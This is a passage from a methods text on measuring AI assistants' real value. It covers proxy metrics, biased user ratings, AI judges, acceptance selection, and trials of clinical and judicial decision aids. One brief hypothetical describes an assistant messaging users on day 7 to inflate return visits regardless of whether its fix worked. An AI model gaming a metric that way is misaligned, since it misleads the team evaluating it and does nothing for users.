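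The number of experiments needed to validate a proxy depends on the claim. A proxy no better than a coin flip would agree with the outcome in five straight experiments only 3% of the time, so five straight agreements are decent evidence that the proxy is better than chance. To show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than one time in ten, a team needs 29 straight agreements. Sigerson and colleagues likewise say that a few long experiments can be enough to evaluate an index, but that learning its weights from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components, and usually more.

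These counts apply when the team knows which way each outcome really moved. With 1,000 requests per model, an experiment shows the wrong sign for a true one-point gap about a third of the time. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando and found that only about a tenth of the variation in measured long-term effects was real. A few experiments with large effects also dominated the comparison, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments provided only about as much information as ten.

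Chance differences between the users in each arm can make a proxy look more predictive than it is. If one arm happens to get more experts, it will have more thumbs-ups and more working fixes, even when both arms use the same model. If thumbs and outcomes have a correlation of 0.6 across users, the estimated effects on each would have the same sign in about 70% of experiments with no real effect. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that this bias can be large even with many experiments if their effects are weak. The simplest remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then estimate the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. With no real effect, the two estimates would then have the same sign only half the time.

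Statisticians can also estimate the shared error and subtract it. This is right for estimating how strongly the two effects are related, but Provenzano found that it can lead to a worse choice of proxy. At Zalando, the proxies with the most shared error also tended to track the outcome best. Subtracting that error shrank the differences between candidates without reducing the noise. In simulations based on Zalando's data, uncorrected estimates ranked pairs of proxies correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. In the real experiments, no single difference between methods was statistically significant.

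The best proxy also depends on the size of the next experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, who worked with 307 experiments on a recommendation system, score a proxy by

quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects).

Suppose code survival at day 7 has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and a noise ratio of 4, while thumbs ratings have a correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.25. Survival then scores 0.40 and thumbs ratings score 0.54. In an experiment 16 times as large, the noise ratios are 16 times smaller, and survival scores higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.60.

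A company with enough past experiments can use them to predict a new experiment's late effect without modeling individual users. Hartog and colleagues took 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and treated each result as one row of data. For a new experiment, their method finds the past ones with the most similar early effects and uses them to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. The method assumes that the new experiment resembles some of the old ones, but not that individual users' signals carry the whole effect.

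An AI company's archive may hold hundreds of tests of prompts and buttons but only a handful of tests of new models. That may be too few to build an index for new models, since Sigerson and colleagues' participants generally thought that an index works only for the kind of experiment it came from. One participant added that a team can make a good proxy unreliable by optimizing for it. For example, activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 in every past experiment, but stop predicting it once a team starts sending notifications every seven days. Similarly, an assistant that messaged users on day 7 to ask about a fix would raise return visits whether or not the fix still worked.

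## Feedback that only some users give

Some outcomes never arrive, however long a team waits. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated only about 200 of its 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Satisfied users are especially unlikely to give feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages gave positive feedback, because people often end the conversation once they have what they need.

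Suppose model B helps in 700 of 1,000 chats, and anyone who rates a chat rates it accurately. Satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The log then contains 7 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so only 19% of the ratings are positive even though the true success rate is 70%.

This bias doesn't change the ranking of two models if both models' users have the same rating habits, but it can if their habits differ. With the same habits, model A, which helps in 600 chats, would get 6 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, or 13% positive, and rank below B. But if A's failures are less irritating, and only 5% of its dissatisfied users rate, it gets 6 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, or 23% positive, and ranks above B.

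Volunteered ratings can be mostly positive. Among the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, 76% were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November. But we can't tell from these figures whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If 75% of ratings were positive, the true success rate could be 90% or 60%. It would be 90% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and 60% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

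### Three kinds of missing outcome

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* if users are equally likely to rate every chat. The rated chats are then a fair sample of all chats, so the plain average of their ratings is unbiased.

Outcomes are *missing at random* if the chance of a rating depends only on what the log records. The name is misleading because some kinds of chat can still be rated more often than others. Users may rate writing chats five times as often as coding chats, as long as satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate chats that look the same in the log. If x is what the log records, y is the outcome, and R = 1 for a rated chat, the condition is P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x).

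Outcomes are *missing not at random* if the chance of a rating depends on the outcome even among chats that look the same in the log. The example with 1% and 10% is one such case.

The ratings alone can't tell an analyst which kind she has. Every row of this table predicts 7 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down per 1,000 chats:

| True success rate | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
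|---|---|---|
| 19% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 70% | 1% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 30% |

The log supplies two counts, and there are three unknowns. Taking the plain average amounts to choosing the top row.

### Weighting and stratification

*Response weighting* is inverse propensity scoring that uses the chance that a user in that context would leave a rating, instead of the chance of choosing a model. *Stratification* by topic averages the ratings within each topic, then combines these averages, weighting each by its topic's share of all chats.

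Response weighting and stratification both work when outcomes are missing at random. Suppose half of the 1,000 chats are about coding, where B helps 80% of the time, and half are about writing, where it helps 60% of the time. Users rate 2% of coding chats and 10% of writing chats, whatever the outcome. The log then has 8 positive ratings out of 10 for coding and 30 out of 50 for writing, for a plain average of 63%. Response weighting gives the correct rate, (8 ÷ 0.02 + 30 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 70%, and so does stratification, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 60% = 70%.

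If satisfied users instead rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 10%, in both topics, coding gets 4 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, and writing gets 3 and 20. Stratification estimates satisfaction as 0.5 × 29% + 0.5 × 13%, or 21%. Response weighting uses estimated response rates of 2.8% for coding and 4.6% for writing, and also gives 21%. Both methods correct for the extra ratings on writing, but complaints are still over-represented within each topic.

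*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimator for outcomes missing at random. The estimator wouldn't help here either, because its outcome model would be trained on the same unrepresentative ratings.

The right weights would be 100 for a thumbs-up and 10 for a thumbs-down, which turn the 37 ratings into 700 successes and 300 failures. But the analyst can't estimate those weights from the log without knowing how many users were satisfied, which is what she is trying to find out.

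### Assuming how often people respond

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) supply the missing information as a prior belief about response rates. They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers scored by GPT-4. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 7 out of 10, as 62.5% did. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated accurately but were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones. The size of this bias varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

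The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Plain average | Response weighting | Model with prior on response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the range for the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the paper's results show 2.5 to 43. At a maximum ratio of 10, four models without the prior knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points, including a form of topic stratification that missed by 26.

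The model in the last column has a prior that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often. It has no such prior on answer quality. In 50 simulated logs with a maximum ratio of 10, its 95% interval always contained the true value, but the typical interval was 40 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish A's 60% from B's 70%.

The simulation also suited the prior, because the researchers drew each topic's basic response rate from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is 7%. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the prior made the estimate much worse than the plain average.

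A real team would have to estimate these rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off a dashboard by assuming that about half of all answers are good. In the running example, that gives response rates of 1.4% for satisfied users and 6% for dissatisfied ones (the 50% row of the earlier table). The model would then centre its estimate near 50% whatever the true success rate. They reply that the prior is wide enough to absorb a wrong guess, but a wide prior only widens the interval without moving its centre towards the truth. Their other suggestion, checking the estimate against a small set of chats whose quality is known, is more useful.

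### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can also find the range of possible success rates for B without assuming anything about who rates. The rate would be 0.7% (7 ÷ 1,000) if all 963 unrated chats were failures, and 97% (970 ÷ 1,000) if all were successes. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, attribute these *worst-case bounds* to the economist Charles Manski and show that they can't be narrowed without a further assumption.

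For a yes/no outcome, the distance between the bounds equals the share of outcomes that are missing. That makes the bounds nearly useless for ratings. Even if the users who rated were a fair sample, the bounds for A and B would overlap unless fewer than about 9% of outcomes were missing.

The bounds do make it easy to see how much each assumption contributes. The true odds of success are the odds in the ratings multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates:

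successes ÷ failures = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (dissatisfied response rate ÷ satisfied response rate).

With the true ratio of 10, this gives 7 ÷ 30 × 10, or 70 successes for every 30 failures. If an analyst knows only that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, she can raise the lower bound from 0.7% to 19%. If she assumes they are between 5 and 20 times as likely, the range becomes 54% to 82%.

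### Shadow variables

The log may contain the conversation even when the user gives no rating. A *shadow variable* is a measurement that exists for every chat and is related to the outcome. Among chats with the same outcome and context, it must be unrelated to whether the user rates.

Suppose an AI judge reads all 1,000 transcripts and passes 690 of them as resolved. Among the rated chats, it passes 90% of those with a thumbs-up and 20% of those with a thumbs-down. If it passes unrated successes and failures at these same rates, the success rate p must satisfy 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.69, so p is 70%. This is the earlier correction for thumbs with known error rates, applied to the judge. The excess of complaints doesn't bias the estimate, because the analyst uses the ratings only to estimate the judge's pass rates for successes and failures, not how common each is.

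She does need enough ratings to measure those rates. The standard error is about 12 points with 7 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, and would be about 1.2 points with 100,000 chats.

The method goes wrong if the judge relies on something else that affects whether people rate. Suppose it relies partly on angry wording, and angry users are more likely to leave a rating. The judge might then pass only 10% of the failures that users rated, but 40% of all failures. It would pass 750 chats in total, and the estimate would be (0.75 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 81%.

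Classical shadow-variable methods also need the measurement to be detailed enough to give a single answer. A yes/no judge can do that for a yes/no outcome but not for a rating from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues drop this requirement and call the result a *weak* shadow variable. They compute the lowest and highest average ratings that fit both the observed ratings and the AI's scores. The AI can be biased or noisy, but if its scores are pure noise, they don't narrow the range.

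They tested the idea on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5. The interval for the average rating was 0.23 points wide with the AI scores and 2.05 points wide without them. However, they used language models playing the part of customers to determine which ratings would be missing, so the test can't show whether the key assumption holds for real customers.

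Prompts that described the customer's personality to the AI could predict the rating better, but they risked picking up traits that affect whether the customer responds. The best prompts asked a neutral auditor a narrow question, such as whether the issue was resolved. When the assumption holds only roughly, Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis that lets the odds of responding vary with the AI's score by a chosen factor and shows how much the interval widens.

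### Asking a random sample

A more direct solution is to pick 100 chats at random and ask those users whether the answer helped. If they all reply, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points, and a typical 95% interval runs from 61% to 79%. The estimate is then unbiased because the users were selected at random, and it takes less than three times as many answers as the 37 volunteered ratings. A team would need about 350 replies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap between A and B.

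Some users won't reply. If 60 of the 100 do, and 42 of them say the answer helped, the worst-case bounds are 42% and 82%. That range is much narrower than 0.7% to 97%, but still too wide to separate A from B. Sending more invitations wouldn't narrow it, so the money is usually better spent on reminders or payments for the original 100. For code, the team may not have to ask at all, because with permission it can check the repository on day 30, at least for patches that somebody applied.

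The follow-up also shows how often people volunteer ratings. If 70% of the random sample were satisfied, and every 1,000 chats bring 7 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, then satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users rate 10% of the time. The team can use these rates to correct later ratings, but it has to measure them again when a new model might change how often users rate.

### A few human labels and many AI scores

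*Prediction-powered inference* combines a random follow-up with an AI judge. The judge scores every chat, and the human labels correct its average error:

estimate = average judge score over all chats + average of (human label − judge score) over the labelled chats.

The judge that relied on angry wording passed 750 of the 1,000 chats, which gives an estimate of 75%. In a typical random sample of 100, it would pass 75, while users would say that 70 had helped. The correction is therefore −5 points, which lowers the estimate to 70%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but never invalid, because the labelled chats are representative of the rest.

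In this case the judge doesn't help, and the standard error stays at about 4.6 points. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative, which lowers the standard error to 4.0. With the better judge, which passed 20% of failures whether or not users rated them, the standard error would be 3.5, as if the team had 176 human labels instead of 100. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no labels, no method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples unless it assumes more than that the labels are a random sample.

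Real judges may save fewer human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If people were evenly split between the two answers, a judge that accurate would make 100 human labels as informative as about 115 labels without the judge.

A team can't use volunteered ratings as the human labels, because they would bias the estimate. The better judge would pass about 12 of the 37 rated chats, but users gave a thumbs-up to 7. The correction would therefore be −14 points, and the estimate would be 55% instead of 70%. Song and colleagues found the same problem in data on house prices. When they made expensive houses up to ten times as likely to have a recorded price, every version of prediction-powered inference gave biased results, and so did an analysis of the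 recorded prices alone.

The judge also must not learn from the labels used to correct it, because its errors on them will be unusually small. In one of their tests, 90% intervals computed with this mistake contained the true value only about half the time.

An AI judge's error rates, like those of thumbs ratings, can differ between the models being rated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one model's error rates for another to save on labels can make a comparison badly wrong. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

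The judge's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true lead. Fiedler therefore recommends weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

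## When users choose which outputs to act on

A team that scores only the outputs users accepted can pick the wrong assistant, even if follow-up surveys have filled in every outcome that users never reported. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 coding tasks to assistant C and 1,000 to assistant D, and checks all of them on day 30. Another 1,000 tasks get no assistant, and half of those succeed.

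| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted outputs | 300 | 600 |
| Successes among accepted | 240 (80%) | 420 (70%) |
| Successes among rejected | 350 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Successes among all 1,000 tasks | 590 (59%) | 620 (62%) |

C leads by ten points among accepted outputs, but D leads by three points overall. Accepted outputs from D help less, but developers accept twice as many of them. D therefore adds 120 successes to the 500 that developers would have had without help, while C adds 90.

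An assistant can also do well on accepted outputs without helping anyone. Suppose developers accept assistant E's patches only for bugs they find easy. They accept 300 patches, and 80% succeed, the same as with C. But they would have fixed 80% of those bugs by themselves. The other 700 tasks succeed 37% of the time, so E's overall rate is 50%, the same as with no assistant. Someone who looks only at accepted outputs can't distinguish E from C.

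The unfair comparison also looks more convincing than the fair one. C's ten-point lead among accepted outputs is 3.4 standard errors from zero, while D's three-point lead overall is 1.4. A team would need about 4,200 tasks per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting D's lead.

### Comparing assistants as assigned

The bottom row of the table compares the assistants' values across all the tasks assigned to them, whether or not developers accepted the outputs. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* comparison. Each task went to a randomly chosen assistant, so the comparison needs no assumption about why developers accept some outputs and reject others.

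The team needs outcomes for tasks where the user rejected the output, but most logs lack them. After rejecting a patch, a developer may fix the bug by hand or with another tool, and nothing connects that fix to the original request. The team therefore has to track what happens to the bug rather than to the patch.

Counting every rejected patch as a failure would instead measure only how often the assistant's own patch solves the problem. By this measure, C scores 24% and D scores 42%. If developers accepted 900 of another assistant's 1,000 patches and 45% of those succeeded, it would score 40.5%, well above C. But if half of the 100 tasks with rejected patches also succeeded, the overall success rate would be 45.5%, so developers would be better off without that assistant.

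Assigning each task separately can also let one assistant's output affect the other's results. A developer who sees a good technique in D's patch on Monday may use it on one of C's tasks on Tuesday. Assigning developers instead of tasks avoids most of this, but one developer's tasks tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra task adds less information. With 20 tasks per developer and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes from the same developer, the team would need about 12,000 tasks per assistant instead of 4,200.

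### Random display as an instrument

A team may also want to know how much an output helps the people who act on it. People who accept outputs may have different tasks and skills from people who reject them, so comparing the two groups won't measure this. The team can instead use an *instrument*, which is something that changes whether people act on an output but affects the outcome in no other way. Here the instrument is the random choice of whether to show the developer an output.

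Among the 1,000 tasks with D, there are 600 accepters and 400 rejecters. The group without an assistant should contain about the same mix, although nobody knows which developers would have accepted. If a rejected suggestion changes nothing, the 400 do equally well in both groups, and the 600 must account for all 120 extra successes:

effect on accepters = effect of display ÷ share who accept.

For D this is 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 points. For C it is 0.09 ÷ 0.3, or 30 points, and for E it is zero. With 1,000 tasks per group, the 95% intervals are 13 to 27 points for D and 16 to 44 for C.

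So C's accepted outputs seem to help more than D's. But the two figures come from different tasks, and C might do no better than D on the tasks where developers accept D's outputs. The larger effect also doesn't justify choosing C for everyone, since developers would ignore most of its outputs.

The condition that a rejected suggestion changes nothing is called the *exclusion restriction*, and assistants can easily break it. A developer might read D's patch for the date bug, realise that the problem is in the time-zone table, and then delete the patch and write a better one. The log records a rejection, but the suggestion helped. A misleading patch could equally send her to the wrong file. In either case the calculation gives

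estimate = effect on accepters + (share who reject ÷ share who accept) × effect on rejecters.

If seeing D's patches raises success by 10 points among the 400 rejecters, the true effect on accepters is about 13 points, not 20. D's overall success rate is still 62%, so the comparison as assigned remains correct.

The error grows as acceptance falls. In the Copilot logs that Mozannar and colleagues studied, programmers accepted 33,523 of 168,807 suggestions, or about a fifth. At that rate, each point of effect on rejecters would shift the estimate by four points. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that rejected suggestions may still be useful, but they leave this out of their calculations. If the outcome is time spent, the condition almost always fails, because reading a suggestion takes time even when the user rejects it.

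If developers almost never accept D's outputs on some kind of task, the team can use that task to partly test the condition. If the condition holds, showing those outputs should make no difference. If it does, rejected suggestions are affecting developers. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the condition holds, since developers may learn more from rejected suggestions on other tasks.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

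*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of almost 40,000 patient visits in which clinicians were free to ignore an AI assistant's advice. The assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but didn't have to change anything.

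Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Outside physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had access. The main analysis compared visits by whether the clinician had been assigned access, including visits where clinicians ignored the advice. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits). OpenAI funded the study, and several of its authors worked there or at Penda.

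The tool also ran in *shadow mode* for the other clinicians, logging the alerts it would have shown them. This let Penda see how much of the difference came from clinicians acting on the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, so showing the alerts had little effect. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of such visits fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among the others.

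The assistant reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards, with the same underlying model. The value of an assistant as assigned therefore depends on its interface and on how an organisation introduces it. A team that tests a model without coaching its users may get a poor estimate of the model's value with coaching.

Clinicians with access to the alerts also learned from them, avoiding mistakes before receiving any feedback on the current patient. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without access.

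This is good for patients, but it breaks the exclusion restriction. An analyst who treats resolving a red alert as uptake would divide the 7-point fall in treatment errors by the 20-point fall in unresolved alerts and estimate that each resolved alert cut the chance of a treatment error by about 36 points. That is roughly the entire difference in treatment error rates between visits that ended with a red treatment alert (68%) and those that ended with a green one (34%). The calculation is rough, but the estimate probably includes improvements that came from learning and from yellow alerts.

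Clinicians' learning also makes it harder to study only the visits with alerts. Korom and colleagues found 32% fewer diagnostic errors in visits with a red diagnosis alert, twice the reduction across all visits. But clinicians with access had learned to avoid some alerts, so the visits that still triggered one may have differed from those that triggered a hidden alert in the group without access. Hidden alerts (shadow mode) allow a fair comparison only while clinicians in both groups write similar notes.

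The study did not find a clear benefit for patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool again and made a larger effort to measure patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to an AI group or a control group and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

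After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics had very different numbers of patients in the two groups. One clinic contributed 585 control patients and 90 AI-group patients. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but 103 clinicians are too few to guarantee that their patients are balanced.

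The trial therefore found no significant effect on treatment failure, but it could not rule out a modest benefit, since the estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. As with the proxy signals discussed earlier, better ratings did not guarantee a measurable improvement in the later outcome.

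Agweyu and colleagues also examined what clinicians did after 1,000 red alerts. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An instrumental-variable estimate for these alerts, unlike a comparison of the groups as assigned, would depend on which of these responses count as uptake. Counting partial as well as full compliance would make the denominator about four times as large and the estimated effect about a quarter of the size.

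A comparison with a control group can still understate the tool's effect if the control group benefits too. A configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access, and clinicians who shared a building could discuss what they had learned from the tool.

### People who would accept either assistant's output

A team might want to compare C and D on the tasks where developers would accept either assistant's output. *Principal stratification* sorts people into groups, called principal strata, by what they would do under each option. Here the four groups are developers who would accept either output, only C's, only D's, or neither. Since each task gets only one assistant, the log never shows which group a developer belongs to.

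Suppose everyone who would accept C's output would also accept D's. Then 30% of developers would accept either, 30% only D's and 40% neither. C's success rate in the first group is 80%, because everyone who accepts C's output belongs to that group. D's 600 accepted outputs are split evenly between the first group and the second, but the log doesn't show which outputs went to which group.

D had 420 successes among those 600. If all 300 tasks in the second group succeeded, only 120 of the 300 in the first group did, or 40%. At the other extreme, all 300 in the first group succeeded. So for developers who would accept either output, D could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than C to 20 points better.

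To get a single answer, the team could assume that the two groups have the same success rate with D, given the logged context. If the context makes no difference here, D's rate in the first group is 70%, and C leads by ten points. But this assumes away the original problem, that developers who accept nearly anything may differ from more selective ones in ways the log doesn't record.

The assumption about who accepts what can also fail, because some developers may prefer C's short patches and reject D's long ones. Without that assumption, the share who would accept whichever output they were shown could be anything from zero to 30%. A developer's group can also change, because running D again could produce a different patch that the same developer would reject.

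### Advice to judges

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) applies principal stratification to a trial of advice to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula used age and criminal history to estimate the risk that an arrested person would miss court or commit a new crime, then recommended either release on a signed promise to return or cash bail. Court staff gave the judge this advice only if the case number ended in an even digit, which was effectively random.

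Imai and colleagues sorted people into three groups by whether they would commit a new crime if a judge detained them and if the judge released them. People in the *safe* group would not commit one under either decision, those in the *risky* group would commit one under either, and those in the *preventable* group would commit one only if released. Useful advice should make judges stricter with the preventable group and more lenient with the safe group.

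This requires three main assumptions. Chance must decide who gets the advice, the advice must affect behaviour only through the judge's decision, and detention must never cause a crime that release would have avoided. The last condition is called *monotonicity*. Under these assumptions,

effect of advice on detention in preventable cases = fall in crime caused by the advice ÷ share of preventable cases.

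The share of preventable cases is unknown but must be positive, so the trial can show whether the advice made judges stricter with this group, but not by how much. Estimating the size of the effect requires a record of everything relevant that influenced the judge. But judges also read a police statement and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, so Imai and colleagues tested how much unrecorded information could change their results.

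The advice had little overall effect in the 1,891 cases analysed. Without the advice, judges released 705 of 943 people on a signature, compared with 705 of 948 with it. There was some suggestive evidence that the advice made judges more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with risky men.

The same approach could sort coding tasks into those that would succeed with or without the assistant's patch, those that would fail either way, and those that would succeed only with the patch. Monotonicity would then mean that accepting a patch never causes a task to fail if the developer would have completed it alone. This assumption can be violated when a developer merges a plausible but broken patch.

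### Outcomes that appear only after one decision

The *selective labels* problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. When a developer rejects a patch, nobody sees whether it would have lasted 30 days, just as nobody learns how a defendant would have behaved if released on a signed promise to return to court when the judge demands bail instead.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that an experiment can still measure whether advice reduces mistakes. A mistake is either releasing someone who then commits a crime or demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second kind cannot be observed in individual cases, but the method can estimate how much advice changes its frequency. The counts published by Imai and colleagues illustrate this.

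| | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The first kind of mistake was 1.1 points less common with advice. Because the advice was assigned at random, the share of people who would commit no crime after release should be the same in both groups. With advice, judges released 0.7 points more of them, so they must have demanded bail from 0.7 points fewer. Total mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed slightly updated data, adjusted for details of each case, and also found no significant improvement.

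The judges did respond to the advice. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 76% when they had. More agreement with an assistant doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

The formula never decided cases by itself in the experiment, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. But the range was narrow enough to show that using the formula alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than judges' decisions did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model now long out of date. Both papers used interim data from one county, but the broader review *Man and Machine* (2026) also concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

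For a coding assistant, this method works for testing changes that affect the developer's decision but not the patch, such as adding a warning label. The team could show the label on a random half of patches and see whether developers accepted fewer broken ones without rejecting more working ones. The method can't compare C with D, because they write different patches and the share that would work may differ.

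Even a test of a label can go wrong, because the label may change the outcome as well as the decision. For example, a developer who sees a warning might accept the patch and then repair it. In court, by contrast, one person reads the advice and another person's later behaviour is the outcome.

Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite several studies in which courts assigned cases roughly at random to judges with different release rates. Code reviewers can provide the same kind of evidence if a team assigns them patches at random. Suppose a strict reviewer merges 60 of every 100 patches, of which 48 work, and a lenient one merges 90, of which 63 work. If the lenient reviewer merges everything the strict one would, 15 of the extra 30 patches work.

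So half of the patches that only the strict reviewer rejects would have worked. The team still doesn't know how many of the ten that both reject would work, so the total is between 63 and 73 of every 100 patches. This calculation fails if the lenient reviewer also fixes patches before merging them, or if the two reviewers look for different faults.

### Several candidates on one screen

Some assistants show several outputs and let the user pick one. The order then affects which output the user picks, a problem called *position bias*. Suppose C's patch always appears above D's. Over 1,000 tasks, developers accept C's patch 300 times and D's 250 times. If they always read C's patch but read D's only half the time, they accept C's patch 30% of the times they read it and D's 50%.

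The usual correction assumes that

chance of acceptance = chance of reading that position × chance of acceptance once read.

Dividing by the chance of reading is another form of inverse propensity scoring. A team can estimate this chance by randomly swapping the order of the patches on a small share of tasks, much as Bing randomised the positions of its advertisements. If developers accept the same patches half as often in second place, the team divides by 0.5 to correct for that position.

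The correction assumes that position affects only whether developers read a patch, but they may also trust the top patch more because the assistant put it first. They may also stop reading once they find a patch that is good enough, so the chance that they read the second patch depends on the quality of the first. Suppose developers accept D's patch 40% of the time when they read it. If 70% read it when it appears below a weak patch and 30% when it appears below a strong one, dividing by a fixed reading rate of 0.5 would give estimated acceptance rates of 56% and 24% for the same patch.

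Even a perfect correction estimates only how often developers would accept a patch if they read it, not whether the patch works. The team can use the random order as an instrument to help with that too. Suppose putting D's patch first makes 30% of developers switch from C's patch to D's and raises the overall success rate by three percentage points. For those developers, D's patch succeeds more often than C's by 0.03 ÷ 0.3, or ten percentage points.

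That estimate applies only to people who take whichever patch comes first, who are probably the least careful readers. It also assumes that the order changes nothing except which patch they use. This assumption fails if reading D's patch first helps a developer find and fix a fault in C's.

### Learning from rejected outputs

A rejection is weak evidence that an output was bad, so a team that labelled every rejected output a failure would count many good answers as bad. Experts rated about 92% of the advice in the 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Penda had also found that clinicians often failed to act on correct and useful feedback from an earlier version of AI Consult.

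Outcomes on rejected tasks also show how much the accepted outputs helped. Of D's 400 rejected tasks, 200 succeeded. Without D, the 1,000 tasks would have had 500 successes. If the rejected suggestions changed nothing, 200 of those would have been on the rejected tasks, leaving 300 on the 600 accepted tasks, or 50%. The accepted tasks actually succeeded 70% of the time, a 20-point effect that matches the estimate from the instrument. For E, the low success rate on rejected tasks shows that developers had accepted its help on easy ones.

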